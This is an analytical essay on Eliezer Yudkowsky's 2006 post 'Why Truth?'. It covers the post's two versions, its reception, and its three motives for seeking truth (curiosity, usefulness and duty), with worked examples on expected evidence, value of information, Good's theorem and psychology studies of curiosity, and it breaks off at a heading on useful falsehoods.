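# Yudkowsky's "Why Truth?": curiosity, usefulness and moral duty as reasons to seek truth

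## The essay, its two versions and its readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Why Truth?* is a short essay on why a person might want true beliefs. Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, posted it on 27 November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgment. He discusses curiosity, usefulness and moral duty, and argues that people who seek truth for different reasons will go about it differently.

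The blog had only just opened when Yudkowsky wrote the essay. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice dated 23 November, lists the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the blog's founders. It reproduces Hanson's description of the project, which begins with the question "How can we better believe what is true?" That question presupposes that we want true beliefs. Some of the blog's first commenters asked why anyone ought to want them, and Yudkowsky wrote the essay in reply.

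"Why Truth?" is an early entry in the Sequences, a long series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. He posted them first on Overcoming Bias and then also on LessWrong, a community site that opened in March 2009, according to the EA Forum. According to LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, many of the essays went into a 2015 e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the book.

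Throughout, the series distinguishes epistemic rationality from instrumental rationality. Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs in ways that make them more accurate. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that best achieve one's goals, whatever those are. A forecaster does well by the epistemic standard if it rains on seven in ten of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Whether she takes an umbrella to stay dry is a question of instrumental rationality. Few people need persuading that they should get what they want, so the commenters questioned epistemic rationality instead, asking what accuracy is for.

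### The argument and its precursors

A curious person wants an answer because the question itself interests them. A person with a practical aim wants facts that bear on it. Yudkowsky's examples are the aerodynamics needed to build an airplane and whether the local grocery has chocolate milk. A person with a sense of duty believes that seeking truth is noble and worthwhile, and will probably think that other people should seek it too.

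These motives lead people to different questions. Someone who is curious may prefer a hard problem with poor odds of success to an easy one, because the hard one is more fun. Someone with a practical aim gives a question more weight when its answer is more likely to change what they do, and when the choice is more important. Someone who seeks truth out of duty chooses questions according to ideals about which truths are important. This is nearly true by definition, since wanting an answer because it is intriguing more or less means putting the intriguing questions first.

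Yudkowsky's more substantial claim is that our motive for seeking truth determines whether a given way of arranging our thoughts is "good" or "bad". A practical aim provides an external test, because an airplane either flies or falls. Curiosity may fade as soon as an answer satisfies it, before anyone has checked the answer. People who treat rationality as a duty can get things wrong and still insist that they followed the rules, a failing he illustrates with Mr. Spock of *Star Trek*. He supports these claims about human behavior with examples and a few sentences on the rise of science, and he cites no studies.

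Curiosity and usefulness were already a familiar pair of motives in philosophy. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Values*, quotes a 1999 remark by Alvin Goldman: "Our interest in information has two sources: curiosity and practical concerns." Goldman observes that the extinction of the dinosaurs fascinates people who will never have any use for knowing its cause, and that they consult a physician or compare car prices for practical reasons. Grimm finds a similar view in the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who also traced the desire for truth for its own sake to natural curiosity. Yudkowsky adds duty to this pair, and the idea that the source of the interest affects the quality of the inquiry.

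### Why the goal came before bias

The essay's original title was "Why truth? And…", and the title of the next was "… What's a bias, again?" The two titles form a single sentence, and the argument continues from the first essay into the second. GreaterWrong (2006), an alternative interface to LessWrong, gives them timestamps one minute apart. In the second essay, online as Read the Sequences' *… What's a Bias, Again?*, Yudkowsky defines a bias as a certain kind of obstacle to obtaining truth. An obstacle only exists in relation to a goal, so Yudkowsky had to state the goal of a blog about overcoming bias before defining the term.

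Yudkowsky then narrows the definition of bias to errors that arise from the shape of the mental machinery all humans share. He excludes obstacles to truth that come from information being hard to get, limited computing power, brain damage or what a culture teaches. Plato was biased if he thought philosophers would make better kings because he was a philosopher himself, and the thought came from a universal instinct for self-promotion. His ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, since he had no way to find out about it.

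Yudkowsky starts with truth rather than with errors to remove. He thinks there are endlessly many ways to be wrong, while the truth is a narrow target, so a list of errors gives little idea of where to aim. He also worries about people who treat "reduce bias" as a commandment and apply a technique mechanically without knowing what it is for.

However, the definition of bias requires only that people want the truth, as Yudkowsky says, "for whatever reason". An engineer who needs the truth for her work and a stargazer who is merely curious could agree completely on which habits of mind are biases. The place of *Why Truth?* in the programme therefore explains why Yudkowsky had to name a goal, but it doesn't support his claim that the motive for pursuing that goal matters. In the last lines of the essay on bias, he gives two reasons for seeking truth, desperate need of the knowledge and then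 curiosity, but he doesn't mention duty.

### The book text and the revised text

Two versions of the essay are now in circulation. The book text is in the 2015 e-book and is online at Read the Sequences as *Why Truth? And…*. The revised text is on LessWrong under the shorter title *Why Truth?*.

The revision dates from December 2018, when MIRI published the first two volumes of the book in print. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* describes the opening sequence, which includes this essay, as substantially reorganized and rewritten for new readers. The changes reached the website some weeks later. In *New versions of posts in Map and Territory* (2019), dated 26 February on GreaterWrong, Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team reported that the posts now matched the new edition and that the site would mark comments on older versions. Most comments under *Why Truth?* carry that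 mark.

It is less clear who did the rewriting. MIRI's announcement names no reviser. Rob Bensinger, who edited the 2015 e-book, presented the new edition to LessWrong in *New edition of Rationality* (2018) and mentioned substantive revisions without saying who made them. The sentences added in 2018 are in the first person and appear under Yudkowsky's name, so it is fair to treat them as his position. But because someone else may have written them, they are weaker evidence that he had changed his mind.

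The book text is probably close to what Yudkowsky posted on the blog in 2006, though the original wording may have differed from both versions. In his preface to the e-book, also at Read the Sequences, he says that Bensinger reordered the posts and rewrote "a bit" of the material. But several readers quoted the essay in comments years before the e-book existed, and their quotations match the book text. They include the lines on Spock's odds of survival, the seeming impurity of practical motives and the meaning of "morality". An early reader noticed that a sentence about a hot iron was missing a clause, and Yudkowsky fixed it.

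In the book text, commenters have asked why we *ought* to seek truth. In the revised text they wonder why rationalists *care* about it, which calls for a report of people's motives rather than a justification. The revised text also replaces the claim that the motive determines which ways of thinking are good with the softer one that the different answers have different characters, which "can shape the search for truth in different ways".

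The book text discusses curiosity, then usefulness, then morality, and ends with the biases. The revised text reverses the order of the motives, starting with morality and ending with curiosity. Only the revised text ranks them. In its last paragraph, Yudkowsky writes that curiosity, pragmatism and "quasi-moral injunctions" are all key, but that curiosity is the "most foundational".

Some of this is ordinary editing. In the book text, Yudkowsky interrupts his discussion of curiosity to defend it against the idea that reason and emotion are opposed. He argues that an emotion is irrational only if it rests on mistaken beliefs or on bad ways of forming them, so fear of an approaching iron is rational when the iron is hot. The 2018 edition moved this passage, nearly word for word, into *Feeling Rational*. That essay comes just before "Why Truth? And…" in the e-book, according to the contents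 list in Read the Sequences' *Predictably Wrong*, but just after it in the newer contents list of *Rationality*. An essay that ends on curiosity leads smoothly into one about emotion, just as the book text ended on bias and led into the essay on bias. The new order explains why curiosity now comes last, but not why someone added the words "most foundational".

The rearrangement also meant that *Why Truth?* no longer prepared readers for the definition of bias, as it originally had, because the definition now comes four essays earlier. Yudkowsky had argued that starting with "What is bias?" takes the questions in the wrong order, but the edition was for newcomers, who perhaps find a bias easier to understand than a goal.

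One deletion affects the argument. In the book text, Yudkowsky also classifies as "morality" the belief that truthseeking is everyone's duty because it is useful to society. Two commenters had objected to this sentence, one of them pointing out that an egoist could think truthseeking a virtue without any regard for society. The revised text omits the sentence, which was the only one in which Yudkowsky classified a motive that is both practical and moral.

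### Reception

The essay is a minor one by LessWrong's votes. GreaterWrong shows it with 189 points, against 330 for "The Martial Art of Rationality", which Yudkowsky had posted five days earlier. People have used it mainly to introduce newcomers to the site's ideas. Posts that link to it include LessWrong's 2019 FAQ, its 2023 guide for new users and Yudkowsky's own 2008 post "Something to Protect". A community project to reread the Sequences in order also covered it near the start, in April 2011. Linking to the essay as a convenient introduction doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it.

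Readers who summarized the essay tended to leave out the third motive, moral duty. Zahra (2009), in *Overcoming Bias Summaries*, reduced the essay to the sentence "Truth can be instrumentally useful and intrinsically satisfying." The same sentence appears on a wiki page created by the user steven0461, along with a summary that mentions only the instrumental motive and a longer one that includes all three. Duty is easy to leave out, since Yudkowsky brings it up largely to warn against it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Emotion* page listed the essay as reading on emotion because of a passage that has since moved elsewhere.

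The bluntest criticism came from a commenter called aceofspades, who was "not convinced that this post actually says anything". Aceofspades argued that people will seek truth if it is useful to them and won't if it isn't. Another user, thomblake, countered with the good point that people often fail to notice what works and that false ideas last a very long time. Aceofspades then doubted only that the details of such a post would do much to correct the problem. The essay doesn't answer this doubt, because Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people who have sorted out their motives go on to reason better.

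### Is the list complete?

Other readers proposed motives that they thought the essay had left out. RickJS wanted truth as a weapon for winning arguments and barroom bets and for manipulating people, and as proof that he deserved an A in school. JohnDavidBustard suggested that the most important reason to seek truth might be that it "makes us feel good", partly by letting us feel superior to others and form a community that values our strengths. A later commenter wanted to separate the search for power from curiosity, and gave the physics of the nuclear bomb as an example.

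Yudkowsky never claimed to have a full list. He introduces morality as the third reason "that I can think of", and in the revised text he offers only "a few different answers". Still, some of the additions may not be new.

Seeking truth for the sake of power falls under usefulness. A physicist who needs to know how a chain reaction behaves is like someone building an airplane, because whether the bomb works tests the theory, just as whether the airplane flies does. A bet also tests a belief, provided somebody looks up the answer afterwards. The pleasure of finding things out is a form of curiosity.

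Grades, status and victory in argument are harder to place under the three headings. They fit under usefulness in the sense that knowledge helps a person get something they want. But Yudkowsky values the practical motive for its outside check on beliefs, and here the check is other people's opinion. A student whose examiner is mistaken gets a better mark by repeating the mistake. A debater needs to know what will persuade the audience, and the truth about the disputed question may get in the way. Someone who enjoys feeling superior can enjoy it just as much while wrong. So these motives fit the three headings only if "usefulness" includes goals that appearing to know serves as well as knowing does, and Yudkowsky's main argument for usefulness fails for those goals.

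One more entry in RickJS's list is hard to classify. He wrote that he had never found a practical use for the history he knew, yet it had shaped his whole view of the world and eventually brought him out of retirement to work on "saving humanity". Another commenter made the point more generally, writing that a person who understands the world better may stop wanting what they wanted before. In Yudkowsky's account of practical truthseeking, a question's importance depends on how it bears on choices, given the goals a person already has. The account offers no obvious way to value an answer that changes those goals, so a person who went looking for such answers would need some other reason to start.

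## Curiosity: wanting to know for its own sake

Yudkowsky praises curiosity more warmly than the other two motives. His earlier "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", a 2006 list of intellectual virtues, begins with curiosity and ranks a "burning itch to know" above a solemn vow to seek the truth.

To be curious in Yudkowsky's sense, a person has to feel ignorant of something and want to stop being ignorant, whatever the answer turns out to be. This is stricter than having a taste for intriguing or difficult questions. In *The Meditation on Curiosity* (2007), he quotes the older list's claim that questioning is pointless for someone who thinks she already knows the answer or would rather not know it.

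### Curiosity as a rational emotion

Yudkowsky expected some readers to object that curiosity is an emotion and so can't be part of rationality. In the book text, at Read the Sequences, he suggests that people who oppose emotion to reason are actually contrasting fast perceptual judgments with slow deliberate ones. Either kind can be right or wrong. He calls an emotion irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs or on bad ways of forming them, which applies to calm as well as fear. If a hot iron is approaching and you stay calm because you believe it is cool, your calm is irrational.

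A commenter on *Why Truth?*, royf, pointed out that the example conflates whether a belief is true with whether it follows from the evidence. Suppose the iron has been cool the last 107 times it came near your face, but is hot on the 108th. Your belief that it is cool is false, yet it follows from everything you have observed. Royf added that beliefs come in degrees and that a burn is far worse than a needless flinch, so it can be reasonable to fear the iron without being certain it is hot.

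Royf is right about the example, but the definition mostly holds. Partway through it, Yudkowsky corrects "mistaken beliefs" to "mistake-producing epistemic conduct", and by the second standard the unlucky person's calm was rational. The definition also gives sensible results for curiosity, which rests on the belief that there is something to find out. If a woman wonders how her horoscope predicted her promotion, her curiosity is irrational because it rests on a bad inference. But the definition shows only that curiosity need not be irrational. An emotion can rest on sound beliefs and still be a poor guide to the truth, so Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that curious people inquire better.

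### Wanting to have investigated

In *The Meditation on Curiosity*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who starts by thinking she has a duty to criticize her own beliefs. He borrows the novelist Roger Zelazny's distinction between "wanting to be an author" and "wanting to write". Yudkowsky argues that the dutiful person comes to want to *have investigated*, rather than to investigate, so that she can say afterwards that her faith isn't blind.

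She thinks of an objection to her belief, then of a counterargument, and stops there. She does the same with several more objections until she feels she has done her duty, and then she ends the inquiry. Yudkowsky calls this motivated stopping, which means ending an inquiry once it reaches a comfortable point, whether or not the question is settled. She had been troubled because she thought of herself as a rationalist but had never tried to criticize the belief, and she no longer feels troubled. The probability she finally reports is high enough to let her keep her plans, but not so high that she or other rationalists would find it implausible.

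A curious person investigates because she wants to know, not out of duty. She looks for evidence where it is most likely to change her mind, or tries the approach least like those she has already tried. Yudkowsky expects her probabilities to change as a result, and she doesn't mind whether they go up or down.

Yudkowsky's comparison between the dutiful inquirer and the curious one isn't quite even, though many people will recognize the dutiful inquirer. He gives her a belief that she wants to keep and plans that depend on it, while the curious person has no stake in the answer. That stake, more than her sense of duty, might be the main reason her inquiry goes wrong. An auditor who checks a stranger's accounts only from duty isn't tempted to stop at a reassuring answer, but someone curious about whether her own business will fail is strongly tempted to.

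### What an honest inquirer can expect

The curious person's indifference to direction has a basis in probability theory, in a rule that Yudkowsky explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence that might turn up. H can be true together with E or true without it, so the probability of H is the sum of those two cases:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

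Here P(H|E) means the probability of H given that E has turned up. The right-hand side averages the two beliefs a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. That average must equal her current belief, so if she expects looking to make her more confident on average, she should raise her confidence now.

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Judges took an accused woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt. They also took calm as proof, because witches were thought to put on a bold front. Under the rule, if fear makes guilt more likely, calm must make it less likely, so a judge who counts both against her learns nothing from either.

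Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 70% and is about to run a test. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the result will raise her belief to 75%. In the other 10% of cases, the result must lower it to 25%, because 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. Her expected shift is zero, since a 90% chance of gaining 5 points exactly offsets a 10% chance of losing 45.

In *The Meditation on Curiosity*, Yudkowsky advises a person whose belief stands at 70% to be as ready to lower it to 69% as to raise it to 71%, and says that belief should be "evenly poised to shift in either direction". That describes only the case in which both moves are equally likely and equally large. He is more exact in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, where he says that a strong chance of weak evidence one way must be balanced by a weak chance of strong evidence the other way. So a person can honestly expect an inquiry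 to support what she already thinks, as long as she is prepared to lower her confidence a lot if it doesn't.

The rule also helps explain the advice to look where belief is most likely to move. Nobody can expect an inquiry to move their belief in a chosen direction, but they can expect some inquiries to move it more than others. The test above would shift the person's belief by 9 points on average, counting rises and falls alike. A test with an even chance of leaving her at 69% or 71% would shift it by one point. If she is curious in Yudkowsky's sense, she will choose the first test.

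### When curiosity doesn't come

Yudkowsky writes that there is no good substitute for real curiosity, but he admits that nobody can produce it by willing it, "any more than you can will your foot to feel warm", and that sometimes a solemn vow is all a person has. This is awkward because he recommends curiosity over duty, and the people who most need that recommendation can't simply follow it.

Yudkowsky offers several remedies for someone who investigates out of duty rather than curiosity. She can watch for small sparks of interest, or for places where she doesn't know the answer. She can pay particular attention to the possibilities she flinches from. She can ask whether she would be looking at this argument if she were curious, and whether she is attacking her belief at its strong points and rehearsing evidence she already had. Thinking about conservation of expected evidence may also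 help, because an inquiry that could go either way at each step is more interesting than one with a known ending.

Yudkowsky calls the last remedy the Litany of Tarski. Someone anxiously wondering whether a locked box contains a diamond tells herself that if it does, she wants to believe it does, and if it doesn't, she wants to believe it doesn't. She then dwells on the second possibility, and on what she would gain by knowing there is no diamond and lose by believing otherwise. So the exercise relies on the practical motive, and she hopes that curiosity will follow.

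Yudkowsky presents no trials to test whether any of these techniques work. By his own account, though, they address the right problem, since all of them try to loosen a person's attachment to one answer.

Curiosity doesn't give everyone a reason to seek truth. When readers revisited the essay in 2011, one noted that some people feel curiosity less often and less strongly than others, just as some people are less often angry, and asked what reason the uncurious have to want the truth. Yudkowsky could point them to the other two motives, usefulness and moral duty, but curiosity would still only explain why some people seek truth, without giving the others a reason to do so.

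### Curiosity that stops too soon

The most damaging objection to curiosity is Yudkowsky's own: it may fade before anyone checks the answer. He gives the same example in both versions of the essay. People were curious long before there was science, and stories about gods and heroes told around a campfire satisfied them "just as well". Nobody noticed anything wrong until the practical successes of certain ways of thinking showed people which answers were any good.

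The same 2011 reader made a similar point about doctrines, naming L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and Saint Augustine as people who seemed very curious. Someone can study a system of false beliefs for years out of real fascination. The system may even hold their interest better than the truth would, if there is always another level to explain.

The contrast between duty and curiosity is less sharp than it looks in *The Meditation on Curiosity*. Yudkowsky writes there that "Curiosity seeks to annihilate itself," and the feeling ends when a person feels that she has an answer. A false answer ends it as well as a true one unless she goes on to test it. A curious person can therefore stop too early because she feels that she understands, just as a dutiful person can because she feels that she has done enough.

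Yudkowsky could reply that the people around the campfire weren't curious in his strict sense, because a person who really wanted the answer would want to know whether the story was true. But if curiosity by definition includes wanting to verify, it is rarer than the ancient human emotion he describes in "Why Truth?", and his praise for it there belongs partly to the habit of checking. The reply also fits poorly with the last paragraph of the revised essay, where he calls curiosity the most foundational motive and explains it through the ordinary emotion, the desire to solve a puzzle whose solution "feels tantalizingly close".

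The philosopher Lewis Ross argues in *The Virtue of Curiosity* (2020) that curiosity is a virtue only when it is discerning, timely and exacting. Roughly, the person wants to know things that are worth knowing, at a suitable moment, and isn't content with a sloppy answer. The campfire audience fails the last of these tests. Ross also holds that virtuous curiosity has to come from valuing knowledge and similar goods for their own sake, which would exclude someone who wants to know about aerodynamics only to build an airplane. But he doesn't require a curious person to be good at finding answers. An exacting astronomer in an age without telescopes could have the virtue and be wrong about nearly everything, so even virtuous curiosity doesn't guarantee true beliefs.

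### Valuing a truth and its being valuable

Some philosophers treat curiosity as more than a motive for seeking truth. Hempel and Goldman, in the passages that Grimm discusses, use it to make sense of the idea that truth has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from anything it brings about. If people want to know what killed the dinosaurs even when the answer has no practical use, perhaps that truth is worth having for its own sake.

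Michael Brady (2009) argues in *Curiosity and the Value of Truth* that the fact that someone values a truth for its own sake doesn't show that it is valuable for its own sake. A man might want to know, for no further purpose, how many times the letter "e" occurs in his neighbor's diary, but the number may not be worth knowing. Wrenn goes further in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, arguing that if truth were intrinsically good, every other intrinsic good would be better. He thinks the best explanation is that truth has no intrinsic value, good or bad.

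A person can care about something whether or not it has value of its own, so Brady's argument doesn't affect the revised text, where the question is only why rationalists *care* about truth. But it does matter for the book text, where the question is why we *ought* to seek truth, and "because I'm curious" doesn't answer that.

### Curious readers and unwelcome headlines

One experiment comes close to testing Yudkowsky's claim that curious people look where their beliefs are most likely to change. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing*, Kahan, Landrum, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) studied whether curiosity about science counteracts political bias. They had reason to doubt it, because earlier work had found that people who understand science better are, if anything, more divided along party lines, and some psychologists doubted that curiosity was a measurable trait.

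The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Curiosity About Science Helps to Offset Political Biases* describes science curiosity as a disposition to seek out scientific information "for personal pleasure", which is close to curiosity as Yudkowsky describes it. The researchers assessed it in samples of 2,500 and 3,000 people, partly by showing them excerpts from science videos and measuring how engaged they were. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans who knew more about science disagreed more about the risks of global warming and fracking, but those who were more curious about science disagreed less.

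Dan Kahan described the experiment in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project. Each person saw two headlines and chose the more interesting story to read. One headline supported the view that humans are causing climate change, and the other cast doubt on it. In one condition, the supportive story was surprising (Arctic ice was melting even faster than expected), while the skeptical one offered "still more evidence" of a slowdown in warming. In the other, the skeptical story was surprising (ice was increasing in Antarctica), while the supportive one was familiar.

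People low in science curiosity tended to choose the story that fitted their politics, while highly curious people tended to choose a surprising story from the other side over a familiar one from their own. Moderately curious people were 32 percentage points likelier than moderately incurious ones to choose the story that went against their politics (95% margin of error ±19 points).

The effect is large, though the range is wide, and it fits Yudkowsky's picture. But the researchers assigned headlines at random and could not do the same for curiosity, so some other trait of curious people may explain the difference. The instruction to choose the most interesting story also encouraged people to follow their curiosity, which voters reading the news may not do. Kahan says surprising evidence is like "bright shiny objects" to curious people, which suggests a taste for novelty that could also draw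 them to surprising stories that flatter their own side.

PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says* reports that moderately curious liberal Democrats had a 44% probability of choosing a surprising skeptical story, so they still chose the one that fit their views more often than not. The article also reports that the results don't show whether anyone's views changed after reading. The experiment supports Yudkowsky on where curious people look, but it doesn't show how they judge what they find.

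### Play and itch

Yudkowsky describes curiosity sometimes as fun and sometimes as a burning itch. Psychologists measure these separately. Interest curiosity is the pleasure of exploring something new, while deprivation curiosity is the urge to get rid of the discomfort of not knowing. A typical questionnaire item for deprivation curiosity is "I just can't rest without knowing the answer."

Zedelius, Gross and Schooler (2022), in *Inquisitive but not discerning*, compared the two kinds of curiosity in four online studies of Americans, with 543, 525, 436 and 516 participants. The two kinds tend to go together (the correlation was about 0.5 in the first study), so they estimated the association of each while holding the other constant. They first noticed the difference in an exploratory analysis, then registered it as a prediction before running the other three studies.

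In the first study, participants read 40 statements and later had to pick them out from among 80. People higher in interest curiosity did better. People higher in deprivation curiosity did worse, largely because they mistook new statements for ones they had read. When the researchers mixed invented terms into a list of real ones, people higher in deprivation curiosity were more likely to claim to know the invented terms in three of four studies. They were also more likely to find depth in computer-generated sentences such as "Attention and intention are the mechanics of manifestation."

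In the fourth study, participants rated how likely each of 16 news headlines was to be true on a six-point scale. Half the headlines were false. For every additional point of deprivation curiosity on its four-point scale, people rated the false headlines about 0.18 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.30, but their ratings of the true headlines didn't differ reliably. People with more deprivation curiosity were also more willing to share the false headlines. Interest curiosity, the pleasant kind, showed no reliable association with belief in either true or false headlines.

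*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why people accept false claims: they may be bad at telling true from false, too ready to accept any claim, or partial to their own side. The result for news headlines looks like the first, since people high in deprivation curiosity were more likely to accept the false headlines but not the true ones. The result for the computer-generated sentences is more mixed, because these people also found more meaning in the meaningful sentences. Zedelius and her colleagues found no link between deprivation curiosity and either party identity or scores on puzzles that people tend to get wrong if they don't reflect.

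Their own explanation is that such people seize on new information about an unfamiliar subject because any answer relieves their discomfort, then resist challenges to their existing beliefs because doubt would bring the discomfort back. That would make the campfire tales a good example of deprivation curiosity. The effects are small, however, and Zedelius said in PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals a dark side of curiosity* (2022) that these people are not "completely gullible" and that, on the whole, they were more open to the false information but not convinced it was true. The studies are also correlational, so they can't show that an itch to know causes anyone to believe falsehoods.

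The questionnaire also measures only part of the curiosity Yudkowsky asks for. It records how hard people find it to go without an answer, but not whether they would be equally content with either answer, and his argument in *The Meditation on Curiosity* depends on that second part. Someone who strongly wants to know and has no preference about the outcome might do as well as he expects, but these studies can't distinguish her from people who only want to end the discomfort of not knowing.

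## Usefulness: wanting truth in order to act

People who want truth for practical reasons don't need every question answered. In *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky says they will rank questions by the "expected utility of their information".

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. It is the expected utility of the best choice after learning the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. Expected utility is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

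### What it is worth to ask about the milk

Yudkowsky gives no numbers for his chocolate-milk example, so suppose the milk is worth 10 units of effort to the shopper and she will make only one trip. The local shop takes 4 units to reach and has milk with probability 0.6. A distant shop takes 7 and always has it.

If she chooses without asking, the local shop is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 and the distant one is worth 10 − 7 = 3, so her best plan is worth 3. If she phones the local shop first, there is a 60% chance that it has milk and she gains 6 by going there. Otherwise she goes to the distant shop and gains 3. Her expected gain is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, so the answer is worth 4.8 − 3 = 1.8.

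Now suppose the local shop has milk with probability 0.95. Going there without asking is worth 5.5, and phoning first raises this to 5.85, so the answer is worth only 0.35. If the time and trouble of phoning reduce the value of the trip by 1, she should phone when the probability is 0.6 but not when it is 0.95.

The call is worth most, 2.1, when the probability of milk is 0.7, because the two trips are then equally good. At 0.5 she is more uncertain about the milk, but the call is worth only 1.5 because she already leans toward the distant shop. So a practical person should ask about whatever would settle a close decision, which may not be what she knows least about. A question that could not affect any decision has no value on this measure, however interesting it is.

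### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information never has negative value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the result to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all her evidence to one based on only part of it, if each correctly reflects the evidence it uses. Good answered that she can expect to make better choices with more evidence.

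Let e be a possible result of looking, and a be one of the available acts. Good's inequality is:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a|e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a|e)

On the left, the person picks the best act for each result, while on the right she has to pick a single act to cover every result. Someone who looks first can still do what she would have done without looking, so she can't expect to do worse. She can expect to do better unless one act would be best whatever she saw. Torsell shows that Good had several forerunners, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

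Ahmed and Salow set out the conditions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must take no money or time and must not make her miss other opportunities. It must not affect any event that the success of her choice depends on. She must choose whatever maximizes her expected utility, and she must update by conditionalization, which means that when she sees a result, she adopts the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that it would occur. Even then she does better only in expectation, since a racing tip can be wrong.

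Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even when looking is free. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance places the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you become about 67% confident that the number is even, pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is, and lose. When the number is even, a glance leads you to bet on odd and lose again, so you would do better not to look. The example depends on the disputed idea that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what your evidence is. Wheeler describes a more traditional Bayesian view, that every apparent exception to Good's principle involves some hidden cost of learning.

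These worries are remote for most purposes, and Good's theorem strengthens the practical case for truth. Even someone with no curiosity has a reason to accept relevant facts that she can get without spending time, effort or money, though serious inquiry usually requires at least one of these.

### Is bias the best thing to work on?

The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that bias deserved the attention that Overcoming Bias gave it. He thought that overcoming laziness, fear, or even "inadequate love of Sichuan chili peppers" was often more important. Bryan Caplan, another economist, discussed Cowen's doubts on the economics site Econlib (2007).

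Caplan replied that people with exactly the right values and exactly true beliefs would always do the right thing, so all wrong actions come from wrong values or false beliefs. He admitted that reducing bias doesn't always help, since the Nazis would have done less wrong if they had been more biased about how to carry out mass murder. But he argued that less biased voters would very probably get better policies.

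Caplan's starting point doesn't deal well with laziness. A man can value his health, know that exercise would improve it and still stay on the sofa. Cowen raised another objection in the comments, writing that "Bias motivates" and that a less biased Caplan would be less motivated. Robin Hanson asked whether there was any evidence that less biased people lack motivation, and Cowen didn't offer any there.

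Cowen's original doubt is hard to dismiss on practical grounds. If truth matters only for what it helps people do, they have to weigh an hour spent reducing bias against an hour spent on anything else. The better choice will differ from person to person, and some people may well be better off choosing the chili peppers.

### The outside check

Yudkowsky's second argument for the practical motive is that it checks beliefs against the outside world. If an airplane falls or a shop has no milk, he writes, that is "a hint that you did something wrong".

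The milk example shows how weak that hint can be. If the shopper gave the local shop a 60% chance of having milk and finds none, she may have reasoned well, since she expected to find none four times in ten. If she finds none on eight trips out of ten, she should suspect her estimate. The check therefore works best for people who try something many times and find out quickly whether it worked.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Something to Protect* (2008), where he says that a rationalist must value something more than "rationality". Part of his case is that people stopped relying on authority because beliefs based on experiment proved much more useful, and that science won because of the power of its technology, not because it sounded more reasonable. He says magic and scripture still sound more reasonable to untrained ears.

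This might explain why the public came to trust science, but not why scientists pursued it. A physicist could work from pure curiosity while everyone else judged her results by the machines they made possible. So even if Yudkowsky is right about history, people may have kept the good methods because they were useful, while those who found them had other motives.

Yudkowsky also argues from his own experience. He grew up believing strongly that he ought to be rational, and says this made him an "above-average Traditional Rationalist" in the style of the physicist Richard Feynman and the novelist Robert Heinlein, "and nothing more". He improved further only when he had something very important to do.

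He explains that a person's idea of rationality may be wrong. Suppose she has to choose between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. If she thinks rational people always prefer certainty, she will choose the 400 and feel proud. But if one of the 500 is her daughter, and she can't tell which, she may notice that the certain option gives her daughter an 80% chance of survival and the gamble 90%. Yudkowsky hopes she will care more about her daughter than about her theory of rationality.

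Davis adds in *Something To Protect*, a wiki entry named after the essay, that people whose only goal is to count as rational have every incentive to cheat. When a plan fails, they can claim they intended the result, which they couldn't do if the plan was supposed to save someone.

High stakes can also make people reason worse. A parent whose child is dying may be the easiest person to sell a false cure to, because she badly wants it to work. Yudkowsky gives only his own experience as evidence that desperation improves thinking, and he would be less likely to hear from people it misled.

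Not everyone can follow the advice, because people can't simply decide to have this motive, just as they can't simply decide to be curious. Yudkowsky warns against picking a cause just to have one, and a reader called Nominull asked what to do if nothing felt desperately important except believing true things. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't answer from experience, since his own cause "just fell into my lap".

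### When failure is slow to show

A reader of "Something to Protect" supposed that Yudkowsky got daily feedback from his chosen cause. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't get feedback on his final success or failure for "probably at least another 10 years". Another reader later noted that 13 years had passed and asked what the feedback was.

The admission weakens the argument from the outside check. An engineer whose airplanes fall can change her methods, but someone whose project succeeds or fails only once, after a decade or more, can go wrong for years without noticing. Yudkowsky has two possible replies. He says he likes requiring beliefs to yield predictions, and predictions can fail long before the project does. He also told the first reader that his point was instead that people stop caring what others will think of them when something matters enough. This claim about courage could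 be true even of someone who never gets feedback.

Religion is a harder case still, because nobody can come back to report on the afterlife. A commenter on "Why Truth?" had a friend who argued that belief in an afterlife does some people good by making them feel secure, so there is no reason to tell them it is wrong. The commenter replied that the belief is false, and that it makes people either careless about morality or too anxious about it. The second objection is relevant to someone who values truth for its usefulness, but it needs evidence about how believers behave, and the commenter gave none. If the comfort is real and the harm is small, leaving the belief alone seems more useful than correcting it.

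### Useful falsehoods

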